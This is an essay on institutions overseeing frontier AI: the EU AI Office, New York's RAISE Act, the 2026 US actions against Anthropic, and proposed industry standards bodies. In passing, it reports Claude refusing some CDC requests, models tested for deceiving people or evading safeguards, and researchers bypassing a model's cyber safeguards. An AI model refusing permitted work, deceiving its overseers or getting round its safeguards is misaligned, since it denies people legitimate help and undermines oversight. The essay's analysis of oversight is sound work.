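The AI Office is part of the European Commission department that handles digital policy. Its director is a Commission official who answers through that department to a commissioner, so the office is no more separate from the EU's executive than CAISI is from the US executive branch. The two bodies differ in their legal powers.

The AI Act covers general-purpose models, meaning those that can perform a wide range of tasks, if a developer offers them in the EU. It imposes extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which a model is presumed to have if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. These developers must test their models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and guard the models against theft.

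If the office suspects a problem, it can demand documents. If the documents aren't enough, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can require access to the model through the developer's interface or to the source code. It can then tell the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

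The duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them with fines until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments, known as the digital omnibus, to postpone the rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. The proposal did not change the August 2026 date for general-purpose models. It would also have put the AI Office in charge of many products that developers build on their own models.

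The EU can fine a developer just for refusing access for an evaluation. A developer that obeyed an American request like the one that interrupted the British tests could therefore owe the EU hundreds of millions of euros. It could avoid the fine by not offering the model in Europe, but it would lose a very large market.

The AI Office is in a weaker position before a release than CAISI and the UK institute. Its legal powers cover models on the EU market, whereas the other two often see a model weeks earlier because the developer has invited them. An overseer would ideally have both legal powers and early access, since it may otherwise act only after a model has become a danger, or be refused access altogether.

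The EU AI Office has no general duty to publish the safety reports that developers send it, and the law requires its officials to protect trade secrets. Europeans will often have to trust that someone has read those reports carefully.

### The scientific panel

The AI Act sets up a scientific panel of independent experts to help the office. The Commission's rules allow up to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms. They must be independent of AI developers, take instructions from no one, and publicly declare their interests.

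The panel's most important power is to issue a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU. An alert gives the Commission grounds to evaluate the model but doesn't oblige it to, though an official who ignored a formal warning from independent scientists would struggle to justify that after an accident. CAISI has no equivalent, so if its staff find something alarming that the White House doesn't want to hear, no recognised outside group can put the warning on record.

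However, the Commission selects the panel's members and decides whether to renew their terms. Hong Kong's Chief Executive similarly appoints the citizens who review the anti-corruption commission's cases. A panel chosen this way is likely to be good at catching honest mistakes but less reliable when the Commission has political reasons to do nothing. Members would depend less on the Commission's approval if they served longer, non-renewable terms, or if an outside scientific academy nominated some of them.

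### Trade pressure on the Commission

The Commission has an unusual conflict of interest because it both enforces the AI Act and negotiates trade for the whole EU. EU treaties forbid commissioners from taking instructions from any government, but commissioners would still know that fining an American developer might lead to tariffs on European cars.

American officials have openly linked tariffs to other governments' digital rules. In August 2025 Trump threatened new tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and rules, in his view, discriminated against American technology companies. That November Lutnick, who oversees CAISI as Commerce Secretary, told European ministers in Brussels that the United States could do a deal on steel and aluminium tariffs if the EU changed its approach to digital rules. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, called this blackmail.

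The public record documents the US pressure on the Commission but doesn't establish what effect it had. The Commission proposed its delays to the AI Act in the same month as Lutnick's visit, so the two may be connected, but it would have had reasons to propose a delay even without that pressure. Dozens of large European companies, including Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML, had asked for a two-year pause the previous July, and the technical standards that companies needed to comply were late.

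Fines will be a better test than legislation, because they single out a company. If the Commission fines a European developer such as Mistral but not an American one with a similar fault, or the reverse, competitors will suspect that trade policy decided the matter. To answer them, the Commission would have to publish its reasons in enough detail for outsiders to compare the cases. Moving enforcement to a separate agency would also help, since the people deciding on fines would no longer work for the people negotiating tariffs. But EU governments could still lobby that agency, and the Commission is unlikely to give up one of its newest powers.

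### New York's office

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, creates a smaller body inside the state's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. From January 2027, large frontier developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and the state can seek fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These fines are much smaller than the EU's, but the office will have a legal right to information that CAISI can only request.

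The president can't fire its head, because the superintendent of the department answers to New York's governor. Congress is a bigger threat, because Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, have drafted a wider bill that would strengthen CAISI but also override many state AI laws. Transformer reported that the draft had almost no chance of passing in the current Congress, largely because most Democrats thought it would override too much. If a later version passed before CAISI had the staff and powers to take over, the United States could lose a legally protected overseer and have to rely on one that the White House can reorganise at will.

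## US government action against Anthropic in 2026 and the problem of selective enforcement

CAISI can only ask developers for their models, but other parts of the US government can seriously harm an AI company. They acted against Anthropic twice in 2026. In March, the Pentagon declared the company a risk to its supply chain. In June, a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models. The government had a plausible reason each time, but it is harder to tell whether officials would have done the same to a rival in the same position.

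### The Pentagon's supply-chain-risk designation

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's terms forbade the military to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for the right to put Claude to "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI could do.

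On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Dario Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designations followed in early March, under two laws. Most of these details come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). No US company had publicly been designated a supply chain risk before, according to Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026).

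Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had been negotiating with Amodei, wrote the memo that justified the designation. He argued that the military would be relying on a "black box controlled by a hostile party", which might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. He also complained that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The government's lawyers added that Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. A commander needs to know that a system will work when needed, so it is reasonable to worry about a supplier with moral objections to some of its uses.

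Anthropic answered that it can't see, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the operation, and the health agency had been using an ordinary commercial version of Claude. The government later stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere during an operation and said the real danger was that it might tamper with a new version before delivering it.

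### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic sued over one designation in California and over the other in Washington. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled for the company on nearly all its claims on 27 August. The law in that case concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system. Lin found no reason to think that a company that had openly refused a contract term was planning sabotage. The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. It never told Congress which milder measures it had considered, and the risk assessment came from Michael, although the rules assigned it to the under secretary for intelligence.

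Lin also held that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. Michael's memo had cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason it was a greater risk. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal, which seems inconsistent with suspecting the company of sabotage.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Judge Gregory Katsas found "ample support" for the Pentagon's fears. He wrote that a defence system that depended on Claude might "fail to engage" because Anthropic could train its limits into the model. He rejected the retaliation claim because he thought the Pentagon had acted over the refused contract term, not Anthropic's opinions.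 Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had been worried about sabotage by foreign adversaries, and that contractors would now have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being called a security threat.

The difference between the two laws explains part of this disagreement. The law in the Washington case covers anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a system, and the majority took this to mean "arrange, operate, or control", so it didn't matter whether Anthropic meant any harm. This account of the ruling comes from Anthropic's own request for a rehearing, as described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

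But the judges also disagreed about the government's motive, and the wording of the laws can't explain that. Katsas's explanation is a good reason for the Pentagon to stop buying Claude, but not for Hegseth to try to stop a defence contractor from using it for, say, its own payroll. That wider ban, which was part of the California case, is the strongest sign that somebody wanted to punish the company.

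Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of wide importance. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse considers a rehearing likely because the court has reversed three rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. Anthropic's victory in California does little for its customers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that one surviving designation is enough to put federal contractors that rely on Claude at legal risk.

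### The June export directive

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was available to anyone and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection.

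On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a way around the safeguards on Claude Fable 5. At least five other companies called officials. Officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. That afternoon the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including those who worked at Anthropic, from using Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. This was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

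An official told Axios that no other model had reached the level of Mythos, and that any model that did would also have to go through the administration. Another source familiar with the government's thinking said Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" by dismissing the bypass as an isolated case instead of fixing it or pausing access. If officials believed that a very capable hacking tool had lost its safeguards, they had good reason to act within hours and do the detailed analysis later.

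Anthropic objected that the government's letter gave no details of the danger. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said it should do so through a transparent process set out in law.

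Anthropic later tested rival models on the tasks in Amazon's report. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to find several software flaws and show how an attacker could exploit one of them. Every model Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had a stake in the result of these tests. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist to whom Anthropic showed the report, also thought the government's response was out of proportion to it.

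Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, citing an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. It had also promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to work alongside government testers and a large amount of computing power. The filter alone may have justified lifting the controls. But with its best product off the market for over two weeks, Anthropic was in no position to refuse a request, and outsiders cannot tell how much its promises influenced the decision.

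### How officials treated OpenAI's models

On 22 June, while the controls were still in force, OpenAI released an update to GPT-5.5-Cyber, a cybersecurity model. It scored 85.6% on CyberGym, which measures whether a model can reproduce known software flaws, compared with 83.8% for Mythos 5. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) could not establish why one release had gone ahead and the other had not.

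This looks like better treatment for a similar product, though the comparison is imperfect. The difference on the benchmark is small, and the test covers only one kind of hacking skill. More importantly, the government had acted against Anthropic over a reported failure of Fable's safeguards, and the benchmark did not measure how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

The treatment of GPT-5.6, OpenAI's next main model, is evidence to the contrary. The government asked OpenAI to limit the model at first to partners it had approved, and a source said this was because the model had "Mythos-like" capability (Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026)). OpenAI agreed but said that such a process should not become the long-term default, according to Cybersecurity Dive. On 26 June, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their newest models would go only to small groups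 of trusted partners (Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers* (2026)). OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, after CAISI had tested it further.

Officials restricted both companies for similar lengths of time. OpenAI's general release came 13 days after its limited one, and Anthropic's public model was unavailable for about 19 days. But OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received a binding order three days after its own, when customers were already using the model. This difference may be partly because OpenAI agreed to officials' requests and Anthropic refused. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and the Treasury Secretary (Fortune (2026)).

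A White House official denied that OpenAI had needed clearance, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted". Either the official was right and GPT-5.6 had no standard to meet, or the standard was secret. In both cases, outsiders can't check whether officials treated the two companies alike.

### What a claim of selective enforcement has to prove

The leading American case is *United States v. Armstrong* (1996). Several Black men charged with crack cocaine offences argued that federal prosecutors in Los Angeles had chosen them because of their race. They pointed out that the defendant was Black in all 24 similar cases the local federal defenders' office had closed in 1991. The Supreme Court held that they would have to prove both a discriminatory effect and a discriminatory purpose. To show the effect, they needed examples of people of other races whom the prosecutors could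 have charged but did not. The 24 cases included none, so the Court refused even to make the prosecutors hand over their files.

*Armstrong* concerned criminal charges, but the same two requirements make sense for claims against a regulator. A comparable party must have been treated better, and the reason must have been improper. Both are needed because an inspector with too little time may fine only one of two equally dirty factories by chance, and an inspector who hates a factory's owner may still be right that the factory is dirty.

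Anthropic would have trouble meeting both requirements for either action. In March there was plenty of evidence about motive, since Trump and Hegseth had attacked the company's politics in the posts announcing the measures. But Hegseth had said the Pentagon's other suppliers never raised such concerns, so there was no good comparator, because no rival was known to have refused the same terms and escaped the measures. In June GPT-5.5-Cyber was a possible comparator, but the evidence of an improper motive was mostly reports that Anthropic and the administration did not get on.

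The law on retaliation for speech is easier to use because it doesn't require a comparator. Lin asked whether Anthropic's speech was constitutionally protected, whether the government's measures would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and whether the speech was a substantial reason for the measures. Once the answer to all three was yes, the government had to prove that it would have taken the same measures without the speech, not just that it could have.

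This test suits an industry with only a handful of firms, where a company may have no comparable firm to point to. But it protects only companies that have spoken out. A developer that kept quiet, and suffered because an official wanted to help its competitor, would still have to find a comparable firm.

### The odds of one firm being hit twice

Suppose that five developers are equally likely to be the target of any government action, and that each action is independent of the last. The chance that two actions both fall on the same firm, whichever it is, is then 1 in 5. This is the figure to use if the pattern was noticed only afterwards. If the firm was named in advance, the chance is 1/5 × 1/5, or 1 in 25.

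Even the 1 in 25 chance is weak evidence of bias if the named firm had the most capable model. Fair officials who always acted on the most capable model would pick that firm both times. If they did so only 80% of the time, they would still pick it twice with a probability of 64%. Officials determined to hurt the firm would certainly pick it twice, so the pattern is then only about 1.6 times as likely under bias as under fairness. It would be 25 times as likely if fair officials chose at random among five firms.

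Capability may explain the June directive but not the March designation, which was about contract terms. The same difficulty arises with the designation, though, because a fair rule against suppliers that refused those terms would also have applied only to Anthropic. The two actions weren't independent either, since the March dispute left each side with less reason to trust the other in June.

### Anti-corruption campaigns that hit rivals

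Political scientists have had the same problem with governments that prosecute their opponents for corruption, since the opponents may be victims of bias or may be more corrupt. *Assessing Partisan Bias in Federal Public Corruption Prosecutions* (Gordon, 2009) tests for bias by comparing sentences. A biased prosecutor will bring weaker cases against opponents than against allies, so the opponents who are prosecuted should receive lighter sentences on average than the allies. Gordon found this pattern in the United States under both Bill Clinton and George W. Bush.

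Anthropic's complaint about Amazon's report makes the same kind of argument, in effect that the government acted on weaker evidence than it would have needed against someone else. But Gordon could average over many prosecutions, and there has been only one export directive against an AI model.

Researchers disagree about how far factional rivalry explains anti-corruption campaigns in China. *Weapons of the Powerful* (Zhu and Zhang, 2017) found that rivalry between new provincial leaders and their predecessors could raise the number of investigations of senior officials by up to 20%, and concluded that such campaigns tend to be selective and factional. *Personal Ties, Meritocracy, and China's Anti-Corruption Campaign* (Lorentzen and Lu, 2018) judged the campaign that Xi Jinping launched in 2012 to be largely a sincere attack on corruption. Even so, officials with personal ties to Xi seemed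 to escape investigation, while ties to the other six members of the top leadership gave no such protection.

These findings conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. An anti-corruption campaign can catch many corrupt people and still leave the leader's friends alone. It is hard to measure how corrupt those friends were, because most evidence of corruption comes from investigations, and investigators chose not to examine them.

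### Brazil's audit lottery

In 2003 Brazil's federal government began using a public lottery to choose which municipalities to audit for their spending of federal money, which made it harder to call the choice of targets political. It left out the largest cities and invited journalists and political parties to watch the draw. Auditors visited each municipality selected, and the government published their reports and sent them to the media.

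Ferraz and Finan (2008), in *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, used the lottery as an experiment. They studied 373 municipalities whose mayors could stand for re-election in October 2004. By chance, auditors reached 205 of them before the election and 168 after it, so only voters in the first group could learn the findings before voting. Where auditors found two corrupt violations, publication before the election lowered the mayor's chance of winning by about 7 percentage points, or about 11 points if there was a local radio station to spread the news. Where there was a station and auditors found no corruption, publication helped the mayor.

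Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, tested whether audits changed behaviour. By then the programme had carried out more than 2,200 audits in 1,949 municipalities, and the lottery had picked some of them more than once. Municipalities that had been audited before had 8% less corruption than those on their first audit, and were 20% more likely to face legal action afterwards. A model fitted to the data suggested that officials behaved better mainly for fear of consequences such as prosecution, and less for fear of the voters.

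### Random inspection with only five firms

A lottery among AI developers would have one of the same advantages, because a company that had criticised the president could not claim that it was being inspected for that reason. But Brazil has more than 5,000 municipalities and could accept leaving most of them uninspected in any given year. If a body drew one of five AI developers each quarter, each developer would have a 41% chance of going a whole year without an inspection, and might release several models in that time.

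With so few firms, it makes more sense to inspect all of them and choose the details at random, such as which internal records to read, which staff to interview and which week to arrive. If inspectors chose at the last moment, there would also be no list to leak, unlike when KPMG learned in advance which of its audits the PCAOB would inspect.

The Brazilian results depended on consequences as well as random selection. If fear of prosecution caused most of the effect, a voluntary body that can only publish its findings should have a smaller one. Publication would still have some effect, particularly for a developer that came out well, since it could advertise a good report from an inspector that visits everyone.

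Even if a lottery decides which developers inspectors visit, officials can still show favour in what they do next. CAISI tested models from both Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2026, and the disputes were about what the government did afterwards. Random selection would not have affected the March designation, which did not follow from any inspection.

A lottery also can't deal with an urgent tip like Amazon's. But officials could have tried the same technique on the other leading models before deciding what to do, as Anthropic did later. That would have supplied the comparison that *Armstrong* requires. If Fable alone had failed, officials would have had a much stronger case for singling it out. If GPT-5.5 had failed in the same way, they would have had to restrict both models or explain why they didn't.

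## The plans for a shared standards body for AI developers

In June 2026 the US government restricted models from both Anthropic and OpenAI without publishing a standard for either decision. Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind and now chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, called the action against Anthropic "a bit of a wake-up call", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. Company heads and officials have since proposed several plans for outside checks on all the leading developers. The plans differ most in how much say the government would have.

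### Hassabis's proposal

Google had suggested a body of this kind in June. *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026) described an industry-backed organisation under federal oversight that would set safety standards and verify voluntary audits. On 14 July, Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposed a stronger body that could eventually keep a model off the American market.

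Hassabis modelled his proposed body on FINRA, the stockbrokers' self-regulatory organisation. Industry would provide most of the money, because good researchers and large-scale tests are expensive. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Hassabis told Axios that independent members would hold a majority and that the body should ideally be running before the end of the year.

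The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "frontier". Its developer would volunteer it for review up to 30 days before release. Testers would check whether the model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it deceived people or tried to get around its safeguards. At first the body would write its tests in consultation with the developers. Later it would write hidden tests of its own, so that nobody could train a model to pass them. Once the process had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass before its developer could release it in the United States. If the dangers grew, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

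The hidden tests are the best part of the plan, but they would come late. In the early voluntary period, when the body would most need to earn trust, it would use tests that the developers had helped write. Hassabis also doesn't explain who would appoint the board or who would decide that the tests were good enough to become compulsory. If the developers decided when to make the tests compulsory, they could delay it for years.

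### The Treasury plan and the stalled order

Three days after Hassabis published his essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan. The story, which appeared in Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), relied on unnamed sources. They said Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the plan, which was meant to satisfy both financial firms worried about hacking and AI companies tired of inconsistent treatment. One said President Trump had not yet seen it. It was unclear who would pay for the body or what tests it would run.

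Reports conflict on whom the body would answer to. Bloomberg's sources said the SEC, while Gadinis wrote in September that it would report to a Treasury official. The plan may have changed between the two reports. The president can dismiss the head of either agency, so the choice has little effect on the body's insulation, but it does affect the supervisor's competence. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) notes that the SEC knows more than any other agency about supervising private regulators, but lacks the technical expertise and security clearances to judge whether a model could help make a biological weapon. Thomas would build a new supervisor out of CAISI.

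By late August the administration had circulated a draft executive order to create a self-regulatory organisation for the leading developers. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* attributes this to two people who had seen a draft. Later accounts, also from unnamed sources, give different but compatible reasons for the order's delay. One is that it lacked support inside the administration, and another is that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed it.

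Media reports credit David Sacks with delaying Trump's June order on voluntary testing. Mint's *Inside the White House tussle to sway Trump on AI* reports that his intervention surprised Bessent and Wiles. According to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, Sacks feared that a voluntary review might one day become compulsory. Hassabis's plan openly called for that progression, so it was likely to meet resistance in the White House.

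### Amodei's agency and OpenAI's blueprint

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wanted the government itself to have the power to block dangerous models. In an essay on 10 June, he compared them to unsafe aircraft, which the government can ground, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block ‘dangerous’* (2026). Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes his call for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party" in four areas of risk, including cybersecurity and biological weapons. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* points out that the agency Amodei proposed, unlike Hassabis's body, could block a release from its first day.

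This would solve the problem of developers that refuse to cooperate. But it would also give the president a great deal of influence over releases, because the president could probably fire the agency's head. Congress could limit that influence a little by writing the required tests and a fair procedure into law.

OpenAI's blueprint of 2 June would make CAISI's tests compulsory but would not let CAISI block a model. Developers would have to publish the findings and explain how they had responded. Independent assessors certified by CAISI would also make periodic checks, including on powerful models that a company used only internally. Federal agencies could not use untested frontier models, and the new law would override state laws on the same risks.

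The duty to publish would greatly improve on CAISI's present secrecy. A developer could still release a model after a bad result, but its customers would know about the result. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has separately proposed an American-led international forum, modelled on the United Nations' nuclear agency, that would certify countries and companies.

OpenAI also wrote in the blueprint that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately set the rules. By September it was planning a private standards body with two of its competitors, though it had asked for a public one first.

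### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body based on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Most of the other details come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information. Its article *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the talks began before 12 September, when Amodei publicly called for the industry to slow down and coordinate on testing. *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026), also from The Information, added that the three companies meant to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The body does not seem to have launched by early December.

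The body's tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a detailed Chinese summary of the second report, lists four functions: supporting outside testing before release, setting rules for reporting safety incidents, spelling out how developers should carry out their existing safety promises, and accrediting auditors. According to the same summary, the White House had told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government became further involved.

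The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself. Some members thought CAISI lacked the resources to do enough testing, but nobody had settled how CAISI and the authority would divide the work. Membership was also undecided. Meta and many open-source developers would probably stay outside the first round of evaluations, though the standards might cover them later if their models became capable enough. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that the plan did not yet specify enforcement powers. Without penalties, the authority could do little if a founding company ignored an adverse finding, except perhaps publish the finding.

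People discussed for chief executive, chair or other senior posts included Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under Joe Biden; Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state; and the investor David Friedberg. Possible science advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded and runs METR, and Paul Christiano of CAISI, who also sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. The sources said the group had not formally approached some of these people and might have dropped others. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) says the companies had approached Krishnan and Prabhakar.

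A list with former officials from both parties might help the authority survive a change of government. But the technical candidates show how hard it is to find experts without ties to the companies. Christiano would set standards for a company whose foundation he helps govern. Barnes has no such tie, but METR investigates AI developers, and the authority would decide which investigators to accredit. Both could do the work honestly if they stayed out of decisions that affected their own organisations, but the reports don't mention any rule requiring this.

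Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft already have a joint safety group, the Frontier Model Forum. A person who had been involved with it told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes set up a new organisation to answer public worries without solving the problem. A charter that lets the planned standards body publish adverse findings without its founders' permission would be the best early evidence that it is not such an organisation.

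### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's new official name for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control that each company promised: internal controls on its models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive the reports and make sure problems are fixed. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

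Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord's text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), allows for the commitments to become law later.

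On 4 October Trump announced a government task force called the Super Intelligence Force (CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026)). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and one of its vice chairs is Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon memo that called Anthropic a "hostile party". Anthropic therefore has good reason to doubt that the force would judge its compliance neutrally.

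The force and the six companies met on 3 December and agreed on dates. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies also "will aim to have" a board committee meet by then to review compliance, according to a White House statement quoted by CNA (2026). Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet its commitment to hire an auditor before the auditor had examined anything.

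These dates are better than an undated promise, and an outside auditor might well find faults that a company had missed. But the accord doesn't create an oversight body. It has no inspectors or director of its own. According to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), the accord also sets no penalties and doesn't specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. If six companies hire auditors who each use a different standard, nobody will be able to tell whether a clean report on one company means the same as a clean report on another.

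Each company's reports go to a committee of its own board, and the companies did not commit to publishing them. Independent directors will not always be able to resist the chief executive. Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes at Meta, so a director who insisted on delaying a release could lose their seat at the next board election. Trump also suggested that a committee might oversee the industry, but The Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* notes that its membership and powers were unclear.

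### How founders could use a shared body against rivals

A body with real powers would be more useful than the accord, but it would also be more dangerous to companies outside it. The founders could influence the definition of "frontier", which determines who has to comply. Thomas, who supports a shared body, warns that established developers would want a definition that favors them. They might set a threshold just low enough to cover a challenger's next model.

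The founders could also write tests that suit their own products. Hassabis wants evaluations to encourage digital watermarks on AI-generated images, which Google already adds with its own system, SynthID. Watermarks are a sensible precaution, and other companies use them too, but a developer that already has a required technology will spend less to comply. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* argues more broadly that Google is helping to define what counts as an AI problem. A body that tested only for weapons and hacking might pass a model that badly damaged people's privacy.

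Pre-release access to models would reveal rivals' plans. A founding company could gain a lot just from learning what a rival's model can do and when it is coming out, even without stealing the model. This is a particular danger if companies lend their engineers to the body.

Finally, a company could use the body to delay a rival. If a new model has about four months before a better one replaces it, a 30-day delay takes up a quarter of that time. When every company faces the same delay, the order of releases stays the same and nobody gains much. The harm comes from unequal delays, for example if testers ask only one company for another round of results. An outsider would find it hard to tell whether such a request was malicious or just careful.

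Companies have used standards bodies against rivals before. In 1980 the National Fire Protection Association, a private body whose electrical code many American states adopt, voted on whether to allow plastic conduit for wiring. A technical panel had approved the change, but makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against it. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. The association's expert panel and open vote did not prevent this.

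There is no evidence that Google, OpenAI or Anthropic plans anything similar. Anthropic has promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to its systems, which a company interested only in burdening its rivals would be unlikely to offer. But a competitor deciding whether to submit an unreleased model has to consider what the founders could do with it, because their intentions may change.

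### Meta, Nvidia, Sacks and open-model developers

Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and thinks each company should be responsible for its own products, according to ETV Bharat. Signing the accord, which he called "a significant positive step", was consistent with this view because the signatories declared that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. Under this approach, competitors would not scrutinize Meta, but the public would have to rely on whatever each company chose to check.

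Huang has criticized the warnings behind the plans. In September he called predictions that AI could destroy humanity "irresponsible" and "not grounded on science", according to The Straits Times. Nvidia sells chips to most of the leading developers, so a coordinated slowdown could cost it a lot of money.

Sacks's main argument is about China. When the Chinese company Moonshot released a strong new model in July, he blamed America for "tying itself in knots", partly through efforts to require government approval of models. A rule that delays only American models would help Chinese developers. Hassabis's answer is to test every frontier model on the US market, including foreign ones, but this is hard to enforce for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

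Developers of open-weight models worry instead about being left out of reviews. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that the government's unpublished August framework for voluntary reviews appeared to exclude their models. This spares the developers some trouble, but customers may prefer closed models that look "government-approved". A shared body could do the same harm without banning any models, if banks and hospitals began to buy only models it had certified.

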